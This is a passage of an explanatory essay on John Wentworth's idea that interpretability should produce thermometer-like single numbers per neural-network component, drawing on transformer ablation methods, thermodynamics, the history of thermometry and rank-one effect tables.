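# Can one number per component predict what the parts of a neural network do?

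## What is the idea, and what does it ask of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand; a training procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the program does some task well. For the language models behind today's chatbots, the task, at least at first, is to predict the next word of a text. Engineers design the training procedure and can print out every weight, but they cannot tell from the printout what the network has learned. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that deals with the inside of a model and tests causal claims by changing something there and observing the effect on the output.

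For a long time, researchers did this work by hand. Around 2015, some inspected the neurons of text-processing networks one at a time and found a few that tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets. Today's models are far too big to inspect this way. Barez and colleagues describe the software that has taken over much of the work. Some of it extracts millions of candidate features from a model or searches for the parts behind a given behaviour. Researchers also use language models to write explanations of what other models' parts do. John Wentworth's proposal is about what this kind of automation should produce.

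### The thermometer as a model

Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The proposal comes from a short post, "What Makes A Good Measurement Device?", on a discussion forum where much alignment research first appears. The post is dated 24 August 2022 on LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page.

Wentworth observes that any new measuring device automates a bit of research. A thermometer replaces touching something to check how hot it is, and a scale replaces lifting something to judge its weight. The devices are more convenient, and their measurements are more precise and easier to repeat. In interpretability, the manual method is for a researcher to look at part of a network, experiment on it and form a view of what it does.

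A popular plan for automating this researcher is to collect many written explanations of network parts and train another network to produce more of them. Wentworth compares this to having a crowd of people put their fingers in many things, recording how hot they say each one is, and training a network to imitate their reports. The resulting network would do something, but for science it would be a poor substitute for a thermometer. Some readers of the post disagreed, arguing that human reports are the best measure of certain things.

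The thermometer has two things the imitator lacks. The first is a simple output whose meaning everyone shares. It returns a number, people know exactly what they may do with numbers, and two laboratories that both write down 40 degrees mean the same thing. A description like "fairly hot, like a bath" gives them much less to work with. The second is reproducible prediction. If someone puts an object in contact with one that reads lower, the first cools and the second warms, all else equal, and this happens nearly every time with nearly any pair of objects.

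The number is valuable for what it predicts. A museum's catalogue numbers are also easy to read, but they don't predict what will happen when two exhibits touch. Wentworth concludes that most of a thermometer's value comes from someone having noticed the pattern, and rather little from automating the reading. One commenter on the post wrote that every metric people already compute on neural networks is a kind of scale, though usually not an interesting one.

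The post leaves the scale as an exercise for the reader. When two objects sit on opposite sides of a balance, the one with the higher reading goes down. Weights also add, unlike temperatures, so we can predict from readings of 2 and 3 kilograms that the two objects together will balance a 5-kilogram block. The scale and the thermometer capture different patterns, and nobody could have worked out either pattern just from deciding to assign numbers to objects.

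An earlier post by Wentworth, "The Pragmascope Idea", which LessWrong lists under 4 August 2022, shows more plainly that such a pattern might not have existed. Wentworth imagines a world in which heat always flows from red things to blue things, from blue to green, and from green to red. A thermometer couldn't work there, because for heat to flow from higher numbers to lower ones, red would need a higher number than blue, blue a higher number than green, and green a higher number than red, which is impossible. Proposing a one-number instrument therefore assumes something about how the world behaves, and whether that assumption holds for the parts of a neural network has to be tested by experiment.

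### What the tool would have to do

Wentworth wants a tool that researchers can point at one part of a network to get a short, unambiguous output. From that output, they should be able to predict some of what the part does in many different contexts, almost without exception. A context here means the conditions under which someone measures the part's effect, such as the prompt, the task and the kind of text.

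"Some" is a loose requirement, since even a thermometer predicts nothing about an object's colour or price. "Almost without exception" is much stricter. A number that correlated moderately well with what a part does would be a respectable research finding but would still fall well short of a thermometer. The range of contexts matters as much, since a number that works only for prompts about arithmetic may reflect those prompts more than the part. The output doesn't have to be a number, but a single number is the simplest case and the one that temperature illustrates, so it makes the cleanest test of the idea.

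The post does not name a quantity that meets this description or say which behaviour the quantity would predict. In the earlier post, which proposed a device to display the concepts a network has formed, Wentworth admitted to not yet knowing what form the output should take. Neither post is a plan for measuring how well aligned an AI system is. A commenter read the later one that way and asked whether anyone could measure alignment without first understanding all of human values. Wentworth replied that alignment was not specifically the thing to measure, and offered a mantra: "we do not get to choose the ontology". Some quantities, such as weight and temperature, turned out to be natural to measure, and researchers have to discover which ones are. The commenter agreed, and added that metrics for unnatural quantities go wrong more often once people optimise them.

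The analogy has another gap, which the post does not address. Thermometer readings let people predict what happens when two objects touch, and people can bring almost any two objects together. The parts of a network, however, stay in one fixed arrangement. We need to know what those parts are before we can see what could correspond to contact and what there is to predict.

### The parts of a transformer

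Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The list then enters what researchers call the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory: each layer of the network reads from it and adds something to it, and no layer simply overwrites what was there. At any stage, therefore, the contents of the stream are a sum. In the notation of *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the state at token position *j* is

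X_j = Σ_k c_kj

where each term c_kj is what one component has contributed at that position, the embedding included.

Most of the contributions come from attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Induction heads are the best-known kind. If a story has mentioned "Katya Orlova" and the name "Katya" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the word that followed it, "Orlova", more likely to come next. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other documented kinds, including successor heads, which handle steps in ordered sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday.

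An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", for instance, it might add information about Paris. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and researchers can treat either the whole block or each neuron as a component. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and individual MLP neurons as its basic units. The choice matters for Wentworth's idea because a number that works for heads may not work for neurons, and the post refers only to "part of a net".

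At the end, the model converts the final state of the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The loss measures the model's error during training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39.

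A neural network has two kinds of numbers that are easy to confuse. Its weights stay the same whatever text goes in, while its activations, the numbers a component outputs on a particular text, change with every prompt. For example, an induction head has the same weights when it processes a novel as when it processes a tax form, but its activations and its usefulness differ.

The nearest thing to contact between components is the shared stream. Components affect each other through what they add to it, and a later component may or may not read what an earlier one added.

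### Removing a component, or giving it credit

Because contributions add up, researchers can remove one and rerun the model, which is called ablation. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines an ablation score as the difference between the loss before and after the removal. Suppose the intact model gives "Orlova" a probability of one half, and the model without its induction head gives it one quarter. The loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39, so the head's ablation score on that token is about 0.7.

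Removing a component requires choosing what to put in place of its output, since the later layers still need some input. The simplest choice is zeros. But an activation of zero has no special meaning, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out, and a head whose output normally hovers around some other value may do more damage at zero than if it merely carried no information. The guide describes mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, as slightly more principled. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes resample ablation, which inserts the component's output on an altered prompt, and optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that least harms the model's loss. These methods can give different scores for the same component, so an ablation score depends on the text and the replacement value as well as the component.

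Redundancy is a more awkward problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which researchers could remove a majority of a model's heads without catastrophic loss of performance, even though individual heads had clearly specialised jobs. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing while removing both breaks the behaviour, so each head scores near zero even though the pair has a large score. Ablation scores therefore can't simply be added together, and a low score doesn't show that a component does nothing.

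Attribution scores instead leave the component in place and estimate how much of the output it accounts for. Direct logit attribution, which *Every Component Is a Lookup* describes, measures how far a component's contribution to the stream points in the direction that raises a chosen token's logit. If the logit for "Paris" is 14, the sum might include 3 from one head and minus 1 from an MLP block. The contributions add up exactly to the logit only if one holds constant a rescaling step that comes just before the end. The method also leaves out any effect a head has by feeding a later head, which ablating the first head would reveal.

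Other attribution scores use gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the size of a proposed change estimates the effect of that change without a separate run of the model for every component. In attribution patching, the change is a swap of activations between two prompts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a local linearisation. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate, so it may be inaccurate for large changes.

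On a single prompt, an ablation score is closer to the heat flow than to the temperature. It records the effect of an intervention, whereas Wentworth wants a number that predicts such effects. To work like a temperature, a score measured on one set of texts would have to predict the effects on other texts. The average score over a large and varied sample is a candidate, and experiments can test whether it predicts those effects.

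### Fixed numbers and readings

A candidate for Wentworth's number can be fixed or can vary with the input. A fixed number is computed once per component, either from its weights or from its average effect over many texts. A head's weights, for example, stay the same from one prompt to the next unless someone trains the model again. A varying number is measured from the activations afresh on each input. The post does not specify which kind of number is meant, and its two instruments measure different kinds of property. A stone's weight stays the same from year to year, while the temperature of a cup of tea may fall from 80 degrees to 30 in an hour.

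Predicting what a component does is harder with a fixed number. The induction head matters a great deal in a text full of repeated names and hardly at all in one without repetition, so no single number can describe its importance in both cases unless the researcher also supplies some information about the text. Fixed numbers that did work would be very useful, because one table of them would describe the model before it was run on a new prompt.

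Readings get new information every time, which makes prediction easier and sometimes trivial. The final logits predict the model's next-word probabilities perfectly, but we learn nothing from this because the probabilities are a simple function of the logits. A reading is informative when it is taken early enough in the computation, or used to predict something far enough away, that the prediction might have failed.

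Attention weights are an early case where the idea failed. For each pair of tokens, they record how strongly a head draws on the earlier token when it updates the later one, and they are easy to print as a grid. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, early work assumed that the weights showed which tokens mattered to the model's decision, until Serrano and Smith showed in 2019 that they were not a reliable guide to causal importance. The weights were as easy to read as a thermometer, but they lacked its reproducibility when used for this purpose. They may well predict other things.

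Either kind of number can also go out of date. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers keep updating a model after release, an evaluation describes an earlier version. A table of fixed numbers would have the same problem, and someone would have to recompute it after each round of training. A reading is taken from the weights in use at the time, but the rule that connects it to behaviour may have changed.

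## Why does one number predict which way heat flows?

Given a hundred objects, a hundred thermometer readings are enough to predict which object in any pair will warm and which will cool on contact. The objects form 4,950 pairs, and in principle each pair could behave in its own way, so that predicting the outcomes would require a table of 4,950 entries. Physicists can explain why the thermometer readings are enough.

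### Equilibrium gives each object a label

Two objects are in thermal equilibrium if no net energy passes between them when they touch. According to the zeroth law of thermodynamics, if A and B are each in equilibrium with C, then A and B are in equilibrium with each other. OpenStax's *Temperature and Thermal Equilibrium* explains that the physicist Ralph Fowler suggested the law's name in the 1930s, when the first, second and third laws already had their numbers.

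A thermometer measures only its own temperature. The zeroth law lets us use that reading to learn about other things. If a thermometer settles at 40 degrees in the bath and stays at 40 when someone moves it to the soup, then the bath and the soup would exchange no heat if they touched.

If object A is in thermal equilibrium with object B, then B is in equilibrium with A. By the zeroth law, if A and B are each in equilibrium with a third object, they are also in equilibrium with each other. Thermal equilibrium is therefore an equivalence relation, which means it sorts objects into groups that never overlap, so we can label each object by its group.

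The University of Cambridge's *Classical Thermodynamics*, a chapter of lecture notes, works this out for gases. The pressure *p* and volume *V* of a fixed amount of gas determine its state. Whether gas A is in equilibrium with gas C could depend on both pressures and both volumes in some tangled way. The notes write down one condition for A and C and another for B and C, then combine them. By the zeroth law, the result must amount to a condition on A and B alone, so everything about C has to cancel. What remains is

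θ_A(p_A, V_A) = θ_B(p_B, V_B)

Each side of this equation depends on only one gas, so a fact about pairs of objects can be expressed with one number for each object. That number, θ, is the temperature.

But labels alone do not give the direction of heat flow. Wentworth's imaginary world, where heat flows in a circle of colours, could still obey the zeroth law, with red objects in equilibrium with other red objects and so on. People there could label everything by colour and use the labels to predict when heat flows, but they could not build a thermometer, because that also requires that heat never flow in a circle.

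### Why the hotter object loses energy

Two further facts rule it out: energy is conserved, and entropy rises. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of an object's particles are possible at its energy. If there are Ω arrangements, the entropy is S = k log Ω, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For two objects, the numbers of arrangements multiply, so their entropies add.

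The University of Cambridge's *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics* derives the direction of heat flow in a few lines. Suppose two objects touch and a small amount of energy δE enters object 1. Because energy is conserved, object 2 loses the same amount. The total entropy changes by

δS = (dS₁/dE₁ − dS₂/dE₂) δE

The term dS/dE is the entropy an object gains per joule. Physicists define temperature from it, as 1/T = dS/dE, which turns the equation into

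δS = (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) δE

The total entropy has to rise, so δS is positive. If object 1 is hotter, the bracket is negative, so δE must be negative too, which means energy leaves the hotter object. A cold object is one that gains a lot of entropy from each joule. Since each object's temperature is an ordinary number, heat cannot flow from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.

Entropy rises because a rise is overwhelmingly more probable than a fall. When one joule passes from water at 80 °C to iron at 20 °C (353 and 293 on the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero), the water loses 0.00283 joules per kelvin of entropy and the iron gains 0.00341, for a net gain of 0.00058. Dividing that gain by Boltzmann's constant gives 4 × 10¹⁹, and the transfer multiplies the number of available arrangements by *e* raised to that power. A visible flow in the other direction is so unlikely that, according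 to the University of Cambridge notes, it would in practice never happen.

Temperature almost always predicts the direction of heat flow correctly because everyday objects, such as a cup of water, contain an enormous number of molecules. A single electron has no temperature at all. The derivation also assumes that the objects interact so weakly that each one's entropy depends only on its own energy. The notes describe this as slightly contradictory, since objects that did not interact could not exchange energy, and treat the interaction's other effects as negligible.

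Attention heads have no obvious counterpart to energy, because one head can add to the residual stream without any other head losing anything. A predictive number for each head might still exist, but this derivation would not produce it.

### What temperature leaves out

Suppose someone puts 1 kilogram of water at 80 °C in contact with 1 kilogram of iron at 20 °C, and no heat escapes to the surroundings. We can predict from the two temperatures alone that the water will cool and the iron will warm. To predict the final temperature they will share, we also need the heat capacity of each object, which is the energy it takes to warm it by one degree. The heat capacity is 4,186 joules per degree for the water and 449 for the iron.

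Swarthmore College's physics course notes give the method. The heat the water loses must equal the heat the iron gains, so the final temperature *T* satisfies

4186 × (80 − T) = 449 × (T − 20)

This gives a final temperature of about 74.2 °C. About 24,300 joules have moved from the water to the iron, cooling the water by less than 6 degrees and warming the iron by 54. The total entropy has risen by about 6.7 joules per kelvin. If the second object had been a kilogram of water at 20 °C, the starting temperatures would have been the same, but the pair would have met at 50 °C.

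Predicting how long this takes requires a third kind of number, the conductivity of the materials, as well as the shape of the objects and how well they touch. Conductivity also explains why a finger is a poor thermometer. A steel spoon and a wooden one from the same drawer are the same temperature, but the steel feels colder because it draws heat from the skin faster. A network trained to imitate people's reports of hotness, as in Wentworth's comparison, would learn this mixture of temperature and conductivity.

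So even temperature, the best example of a single predictive number, predicts only the direction of heat flow extremely well, and other information is needed to predict the rest. The prediction about direction also holds only when all else is equal. A refrigerator uses electrical work to move heat from its cold interior to a warm kitchen. Rudolf Clausius's version of the second law allows this, because it forbids only a process whose *sole* effect is to move heat from a colder body to a hotter one.

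Melting ice is a harder case. Mixing 1 kilogram of water at 80 °C with 1 kilogram of liquid water at 0 °C gives 2 kilograms at about 40 °C. If the cold kilogram is instead ice at 0 °C, melting it takes about 334,000 joules, almost exactly the heat the hot water releases in cooling to 0 °C, so the mixture ends up barely above freezing. A thermometer reads the same in the ice and the cold water, although the ice absorbs all that heat without getting any warmer. Temperature still correctly predicts the direction of heat flow, but a prediction of the final temperature from heat capacities alone would be about 40 degrees too high.

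The Cambridge notes mention that black holes have negative heat capacity, so a black hole gets hotter as it loses energy. Heat still flows from hotter to colder, but a black hole that loses energy to colder surroundings moves further from their temperature.

Some objects have no single temperature. An iron poker with one end in the fire is hot at that end and cool at the other, so one number for the whole poker would be misleading. Seitzman (2009), in *Zeroth Law*, restricts the definition of temperature to bodies in equilibrium. The temperature of a gas is proportional to the average energy of motion of its molecules, but Rudnyi (2025), in *The Problem of Coordination*, points out that this too holds only in equilibrium. Physicists can usually assign a temperature to each small piece of the poker, but they may not be able to do even that for a gas in the middle of an explosion.

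### Thermometers before theory

The people who built the first thermometers knew none of this physics. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells their story in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes with the same title reproduce many of the book's tables.

Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water. Thermoscopes, in which a fluid expands as it warms, corrected such judgements. A thermoscope shows that one thing is hotter than another, but the spacing of its marks does not show how much hotter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls this kind of scale ordinal. Its example is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness without implying that the steps are equal.

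An ordinal scale is enough to predict which way heat flows. By Wentworth's standard, a good thermoscope would be a success, and so would a ranking of attention heads that correctly predicted some effect in nearly every context. Most of the work on measuring temperature over the next two centuries went into making the differences between the numbers meaningful, as well as their order.

For that, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards. People proposed melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. The temperature of boiling water also varied, though it seemed more dependable than these. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and 100.0 °C in a metal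 one. Decades earlier, Jean-André De Luc had shaken a flask of water for four weeks to drive out the dissolved air. The airless water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled.

Henry Cavendish, who chaired a Royal Society committee on the problem in 1776, recommended exposing the thermometer to the steam instead of dipping it in the water. This worked, partly because ordinary air happens to contain plenty of dust. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam without dust can cool below its usual condensing point and remain steam. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo quotes Chang's conclusion that if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured".

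Two fixed points define only the ends of a temperature scale. Makers divided the interval between them evenly, but thermometers with different fluids then disagreed. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. To find out which fluid expanded evenly, someone would have had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. If we can observe a quantity only through something else, we need a law connecting the two, but we cannot test that law without independent values of the quantity.

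De Luc tried to get around the problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. On a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on alcohol and 19.2 on water, according to the NYU notes. Mercury was clearly the closest. But the method was still circular, because it replaced an assumption about the thermometer with the assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this.

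In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when details of their construction varied, whatever the true temperature was. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 °C and one made with another kind read 354 °C. Air thermometers stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, even when Regnault filled them with air at very different densities. He therefore chose air for temperatures above 100 °C.

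The test needs almost no theory, only the assumption that an object has one temperature at a time, but it proves rather little. Instruments can agree and all be wrong, and two types of instrument might each pass the test yet disagree with each other. Still, it is a useful minimum, and researchers could apply it to networks today. If the ranking of heads changes depending on whether their outputs are replaced with zeros or with an average, the ablation score has the same defect as mercury thermometers whose readings depend on the kind of glass.

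William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any fluid. Thomson found it in the theory of heat engines, which take heat Q₁ from a hot body, turn some of it into work and release the rest, Q₂, to a cold one. Sadi Carnot had argued that all perfectly reversible engines running between the same two bodies are equally efficient, whatever their makers build them from. Thomson's first absolute scale, in 1848, still relied on Carnot's assumption that heat passes through the engine undiminished, like water through a mill. After James Joule persuaded Thomson that some of the heat becomes work, Thomson proposed a new definition in 1854:

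T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

The engine defines a temperature scale that doesn't depend on mercury, alcohol or air, and it fixes everything about that scale except the size of the degree. The direction of heat flow alone can't single out one scale, because stretching a scale unevenly leaves every prediction about direction unchanged.

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson and Joule had to connect the definition to real instruments. They forced gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled. An ideal gas would not cool, so they used the measurements to calculate corrections to the air thermometer. In the table that the NYU notes reproduce, the corrections stay within about 0.04 degrees between 0 and 100 °C and reach 0.4 at 300 °C. Regnault's choice was a good one, for reasons he could not have given. The corrections relied on readings from uncorrected thermometers,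 but later physicists could repeat the calculation with the corrected values and check whether the changes shrank. Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration, in which people use a standard they know to be imperfect to build its replacement.

The instrument came before the theory, since early thermoscopes appeared about 250 years before Thomson's second definition of temperature. For much of that time, leading scientists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Rudnyi notes that James Maxwell defined temperature through equilibrium only in 1871. But even before thermoscopes, people had always known the rough regularity that hot things warm cold ones.

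Thomas Kuhn argued in 1961 that science usually goes the other way, from law to measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight. The law conflicted with some of the best measurements of the time, and chemists improved their methods by assuming it was right. Temperature fits Kuhn's account only at the end, when scientists began using theory to correct thermometers. The early history is more encouraging for interpretability, because people could rank objects by temperature without understanding entropy. But early experimenters had the advantage that nearly any two objects left in contact would reach the same temperature, so almost anything could serve as a thermometer for almost anything else.

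### What molecular collisions erase

The derivation from entropy explains the direction of heat flow, but it assumes that an object's energy is all we need to know about its particles. John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) offers an explanation of why so little information is enough, using the ideal gas, a simplified gas of small molecules bouncing in a box.

The molecules move chaotically, so each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made the uncertainty ten times larger, an observer who knew the velocities to one part in 10²⁰ would lose track of them after about twenty collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. Very soon, everything the observer knew about the starting arrangement is useless for prediction, except the quantities that collisions cannot change: the total energy, the number of molecules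 and the volume of the box. The best anyone can then do is use the standard statistical distribution of molecular speeds for those three values. If the number of molecules and the volume are already known, the only other number needed is the energy, which for an ideal gas is equivalent to the temperature.

This argument does not depend on who the observer is. Even a superintelligence would end up with the same three numbers if it had any uncertainty about the molecules. This helps explain Wentworth's earlier remark that we do not get to choose the ontology, because the gas determines which quantities are worth measuring.

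Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalises the point. Information that travels far through a system, or lasts a long time in it, must be approximately conserved at each step. Related work on "natural latents", summaries that an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system, is meant to identify what such information looks like. Wentworth acknowledges that these tools may show which variables belong in a large-scale law but reveal little about the law itself. For example, knowing that collisions conserve energy does not tell us that heat flows from hot to cold.

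Some large-scale properties of matter have no short explanation. One commenter on the post observed that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C. The answer comes from simulating the molecules. Another commenter thought that Wentworth was generalising from too few examples and should study many particular concepts closely before looking for a general theory.

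Wentworth describes the theory as much less settled for neural networks. If the gas argument is the right model, something in a trained network must play the same role as collisions in a gas, and it is not obvious what.

Running the model seems unlikely to erase detail the way molecular collisions do. A text passes through perhaps a hundred layers, whereas molecules collide billions of times a second, and the residual stream is built to retain what earlier components added. Some detail is still lost, because later components read only part of the stream and the last step reduces everything to one score per token. But what survives depends on the text. The name "Orlova" may have to last through every layer in one passage and a date in another, so what survives reflects the passage more than any lasting property of a head.

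Training is more promising. It begins from random weights and makes very many small, noisy adjustments. If the trained network depended as little on its starting weights as a gas at equilibrium depends on its starting state, a few quantities set by the data and the network's design might describe it. Wentworth thinks that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how data narrow down a network's weights, is probably a necessary foundation here. A commenter replied that the basic theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. Real training explores only nearby settings, so what a network learns can depend on the path training took. Training may therefore stop long before anything like a gas's equilibrium, while the network still depends on how it started.

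Researchers can also erase details themselves, by averaging a component's effect over thousands of texts. This always produces a number, but the number may not predict what the component does on a new kind of text, because the details lost in averaging are still present in the network.

Gases and networks also differ in a way that may matter more than any of this. Collisions make the parts of a gas similar, whereas training gives specialised jobs to attention heads that start out random and roughly interchangeable. An erasing process would have to leave the heads with some quantity in common despite those differences. If no such process exists, one number per component could still work, but only if the table of the components' effects has an unusually simple pattern for some other reason.

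## When can one number per component be enough?

Suppose a researcher removes each component of a network in turn and records how much the loss rises on French text, on arithmetic and on computer code. The results form an effect table, with one row per component and one column per context. Testing 1,000 attention heads in 200 contexts gives 200,000 entries. One number per head can predict those entries only if they follow a pattern. How strict the pattern has to be depends on whether we want to predict the order of the effects, their signs or their sizes.

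### Order, sign and size

Predicting sizes takes the strictest pattern. Here is an invented table that follows it, with each rise in loss given in hundredths:

| Component | French | Arithmetic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 12 |

In every context, C's effect is twice B's and B's is twice A's. If we give A, B and C the numbers 0.5, 1 and 2, and give the three contexts the sensitivities 1, 2 and 6, then every entry is a product:

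effect = (component's number) × (context's sensitivity)

Mathematicians call such a table rank one. The large table above would need only 1,200 numbers, one for each head and one for each context. More usefully, the law predicts measurements that nobody has made yet. If removing B raises the loss on legal documents by 5, then legal documents have a sensitivity of 5, so removing A should raise the loss by 2.5 and removing C should raise it by 10. The law would be wrong if removing C raised the loss by only 3.

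Doubling every component's number and halving every sensitivity would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the choice of unit is arbitrary. The ratios between the numbers stay the same whatever the unit, and C has four times the effect of A. Ratios of Celsius temperatures, by contrast, are not meaningful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale does not mean an absence of temperature.

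Predicting only the order of the components' effects requires much less than predicting their sizes. One number per component is enough if the order is the same in every context. For example, three components with effects (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) in two contexts don't fit a product of one number per component and one number per context, because the third component's effect is 1.5 times the second's in one context and 2.25 times in the other. But the order is the same in both, so any three increasing numbers will predict it.

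We can sometimes learn more from the order of effects across contexts than from the ranking of components within each context. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when comparisons alone can justify a numerical scale. For example, components D, E and F might have effects (1, 4, 5), (3, 5, 9) and (6, 8, 10) in three contexts. Every context ranks them D, E, F. Moving D from the first context to the second raises the effect to 4, while replacing D with E in the first context raises it only to 3. Moving E from the second context to the third raises the effect to 9, while replacing E with F in the second raises it only to 8. If each component and each context added a fixed amount on some scale, moving D from the first context to the third would also have to raise the effect more than replacing D with F in the first. But moving D raises it to 5, and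 replacing D with F raises it to 6. So no rescaling that preserves the order of the effects can make this table fit such a one-number law, even though the ranking never changes.

The sign of a component's effect matters because removing a component sometimes improves a network's performance. Suppose removing A raises the loss on French and lowers it on code, while removing B raises it on both. Multiplying one number per component by one number per context can't reproduce these four effects, because it can't give three positive signs and one negative.

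Temperature predicts signs by a threshold rule: an object warms if it is colder than its bath and cools if it is hotter. In a bath at 50 °C, soup at 40 °C warms and tea at 70 °C cools, while in a bath at 80 °C both warm. That is also three changes in one direction and one in the other, but one number per object still predicts all four. A threshold rule fails only when A has a positive effect and B a negative one in one context, and the reverse in another. Researchers who find that a product doesn't fit should therefore try other simple rules before giving up on a single number.

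### A close fit that gets the ranking wrong

If we change one entry of the first table so that removing C has no effect on arithmetic, C's row becomes (2, 0, 12) and the table no longer has rank one. The closest law, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error, then has the numbers 0.5, 1 and 1.95 for A, B and C, and the sensitivities 1.02, 0.50 and 6.12 for the contexts.

This law does very well by the usual measure. The squares of the nine entries add up to 199.25 and the squared errors to 3.79, so the law captures 98.1% of the table's squared size. But for arithmetic it predicts effects of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.97 when the real effects are 1, 2 and 0, so it ranks C first when C is actually last.

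The fit looks good because the effects on code are so large. They contribute 189 of the 199.25, so a law that matches them can get a smaller column badly wrong with little effect on the fit. Rescaling the columns so that each context counts equally lowers the explained variation to 78%, although the best law still puts C first in arithmetic. Counting comparisons between two components in the same context is more revealing. The law gets two of the nine wrong. Wentworth asked for predictions that hold almost without exception, and a high percentage of explained variation doesn't establish that.

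One very large row can be misleading in the same way. If one head's effects are a hundred times larger than all the others, a law that describes that head accurately will account for nearly all of the table's squared size, even if it describes the other heads poorly.

### Contests between pairs

Heat flow depends on a comparison between two objects, and so do some effects in a network. For example, one head might push the model towards "Paris" as the next word while another pushes it towards "London", and a researcher could record which word wins. A single scale can predict such results only if they are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Wentworth's imaginary world of coloured objects does not meet this condition.

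If researchers have compared every pair of heads and found no ties, they need to check only groups of three for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is enough because any longer cycle includes three heads that form a cycle themselves. For 100 heads, researchers can check all 161,700 groups of three using the results of 4,950 contests. They would also have to repeat the contests in other contexts, since a head that beats another in a geography quiz may lose to it in a news report.

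Ties can also be inconsistent. On a perfect scale, two things that each equal a third also equal each other. Real comparisons establish only approximate equality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and approximate equality doesn't always carry over. A may be too close to B to tell apart, and B too close to C, while A and C clearly differ. A few such cases would show only that the measurements are imprecise, but if A clearly beat B, B clearly beat C, and C clearly beat A, no scale could fit the results.

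### Differences and interactions

Even when a law fits the table perfectly, the components' numbers are useful only if they differ from one another. If every row were (1, 2, 6), each component's number would be 1, and we could predict every effect from the context alone.

An effect table also lists only the effects of removing one component at a time, so it doesn't reveal the redundant pairs described earlier, where removing either head alone does little harm. A thousand heads form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three, so researchers can't simply extend the table to cover every combination.

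One number per component can be enough only if the numbers predict combined effects by some simple rule, such as addition. Researchers can test this on a sample of pairs by comparing the effect of removing both components with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. If the two differ greatly, the components interact strongly, and each number describes its component only while the rest of the network stays the same, because removing another component could change the number.

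### A one-number law in chemistry

Chemists have used a law of this form since 1937, when Louis Hammett of Columbia University published an equation for compounds built on a benzene ring, which is a flat ring of six carbon atoms. One position on the ring carries the group that reacts. Chemists can attach another group, the substituent, at a different position, and this changes how fast the reaction goes. If *k* is the rate with the substituent and *k₀* the rate without it, then

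log(*k*/*k₀*) = ρσ

Each substituent has its own constant σ, and each reaction has its own constant ρ. In an effect table, the substituents would be the rows, the reactions the columns and log(*k*/*k₀*) the entries.

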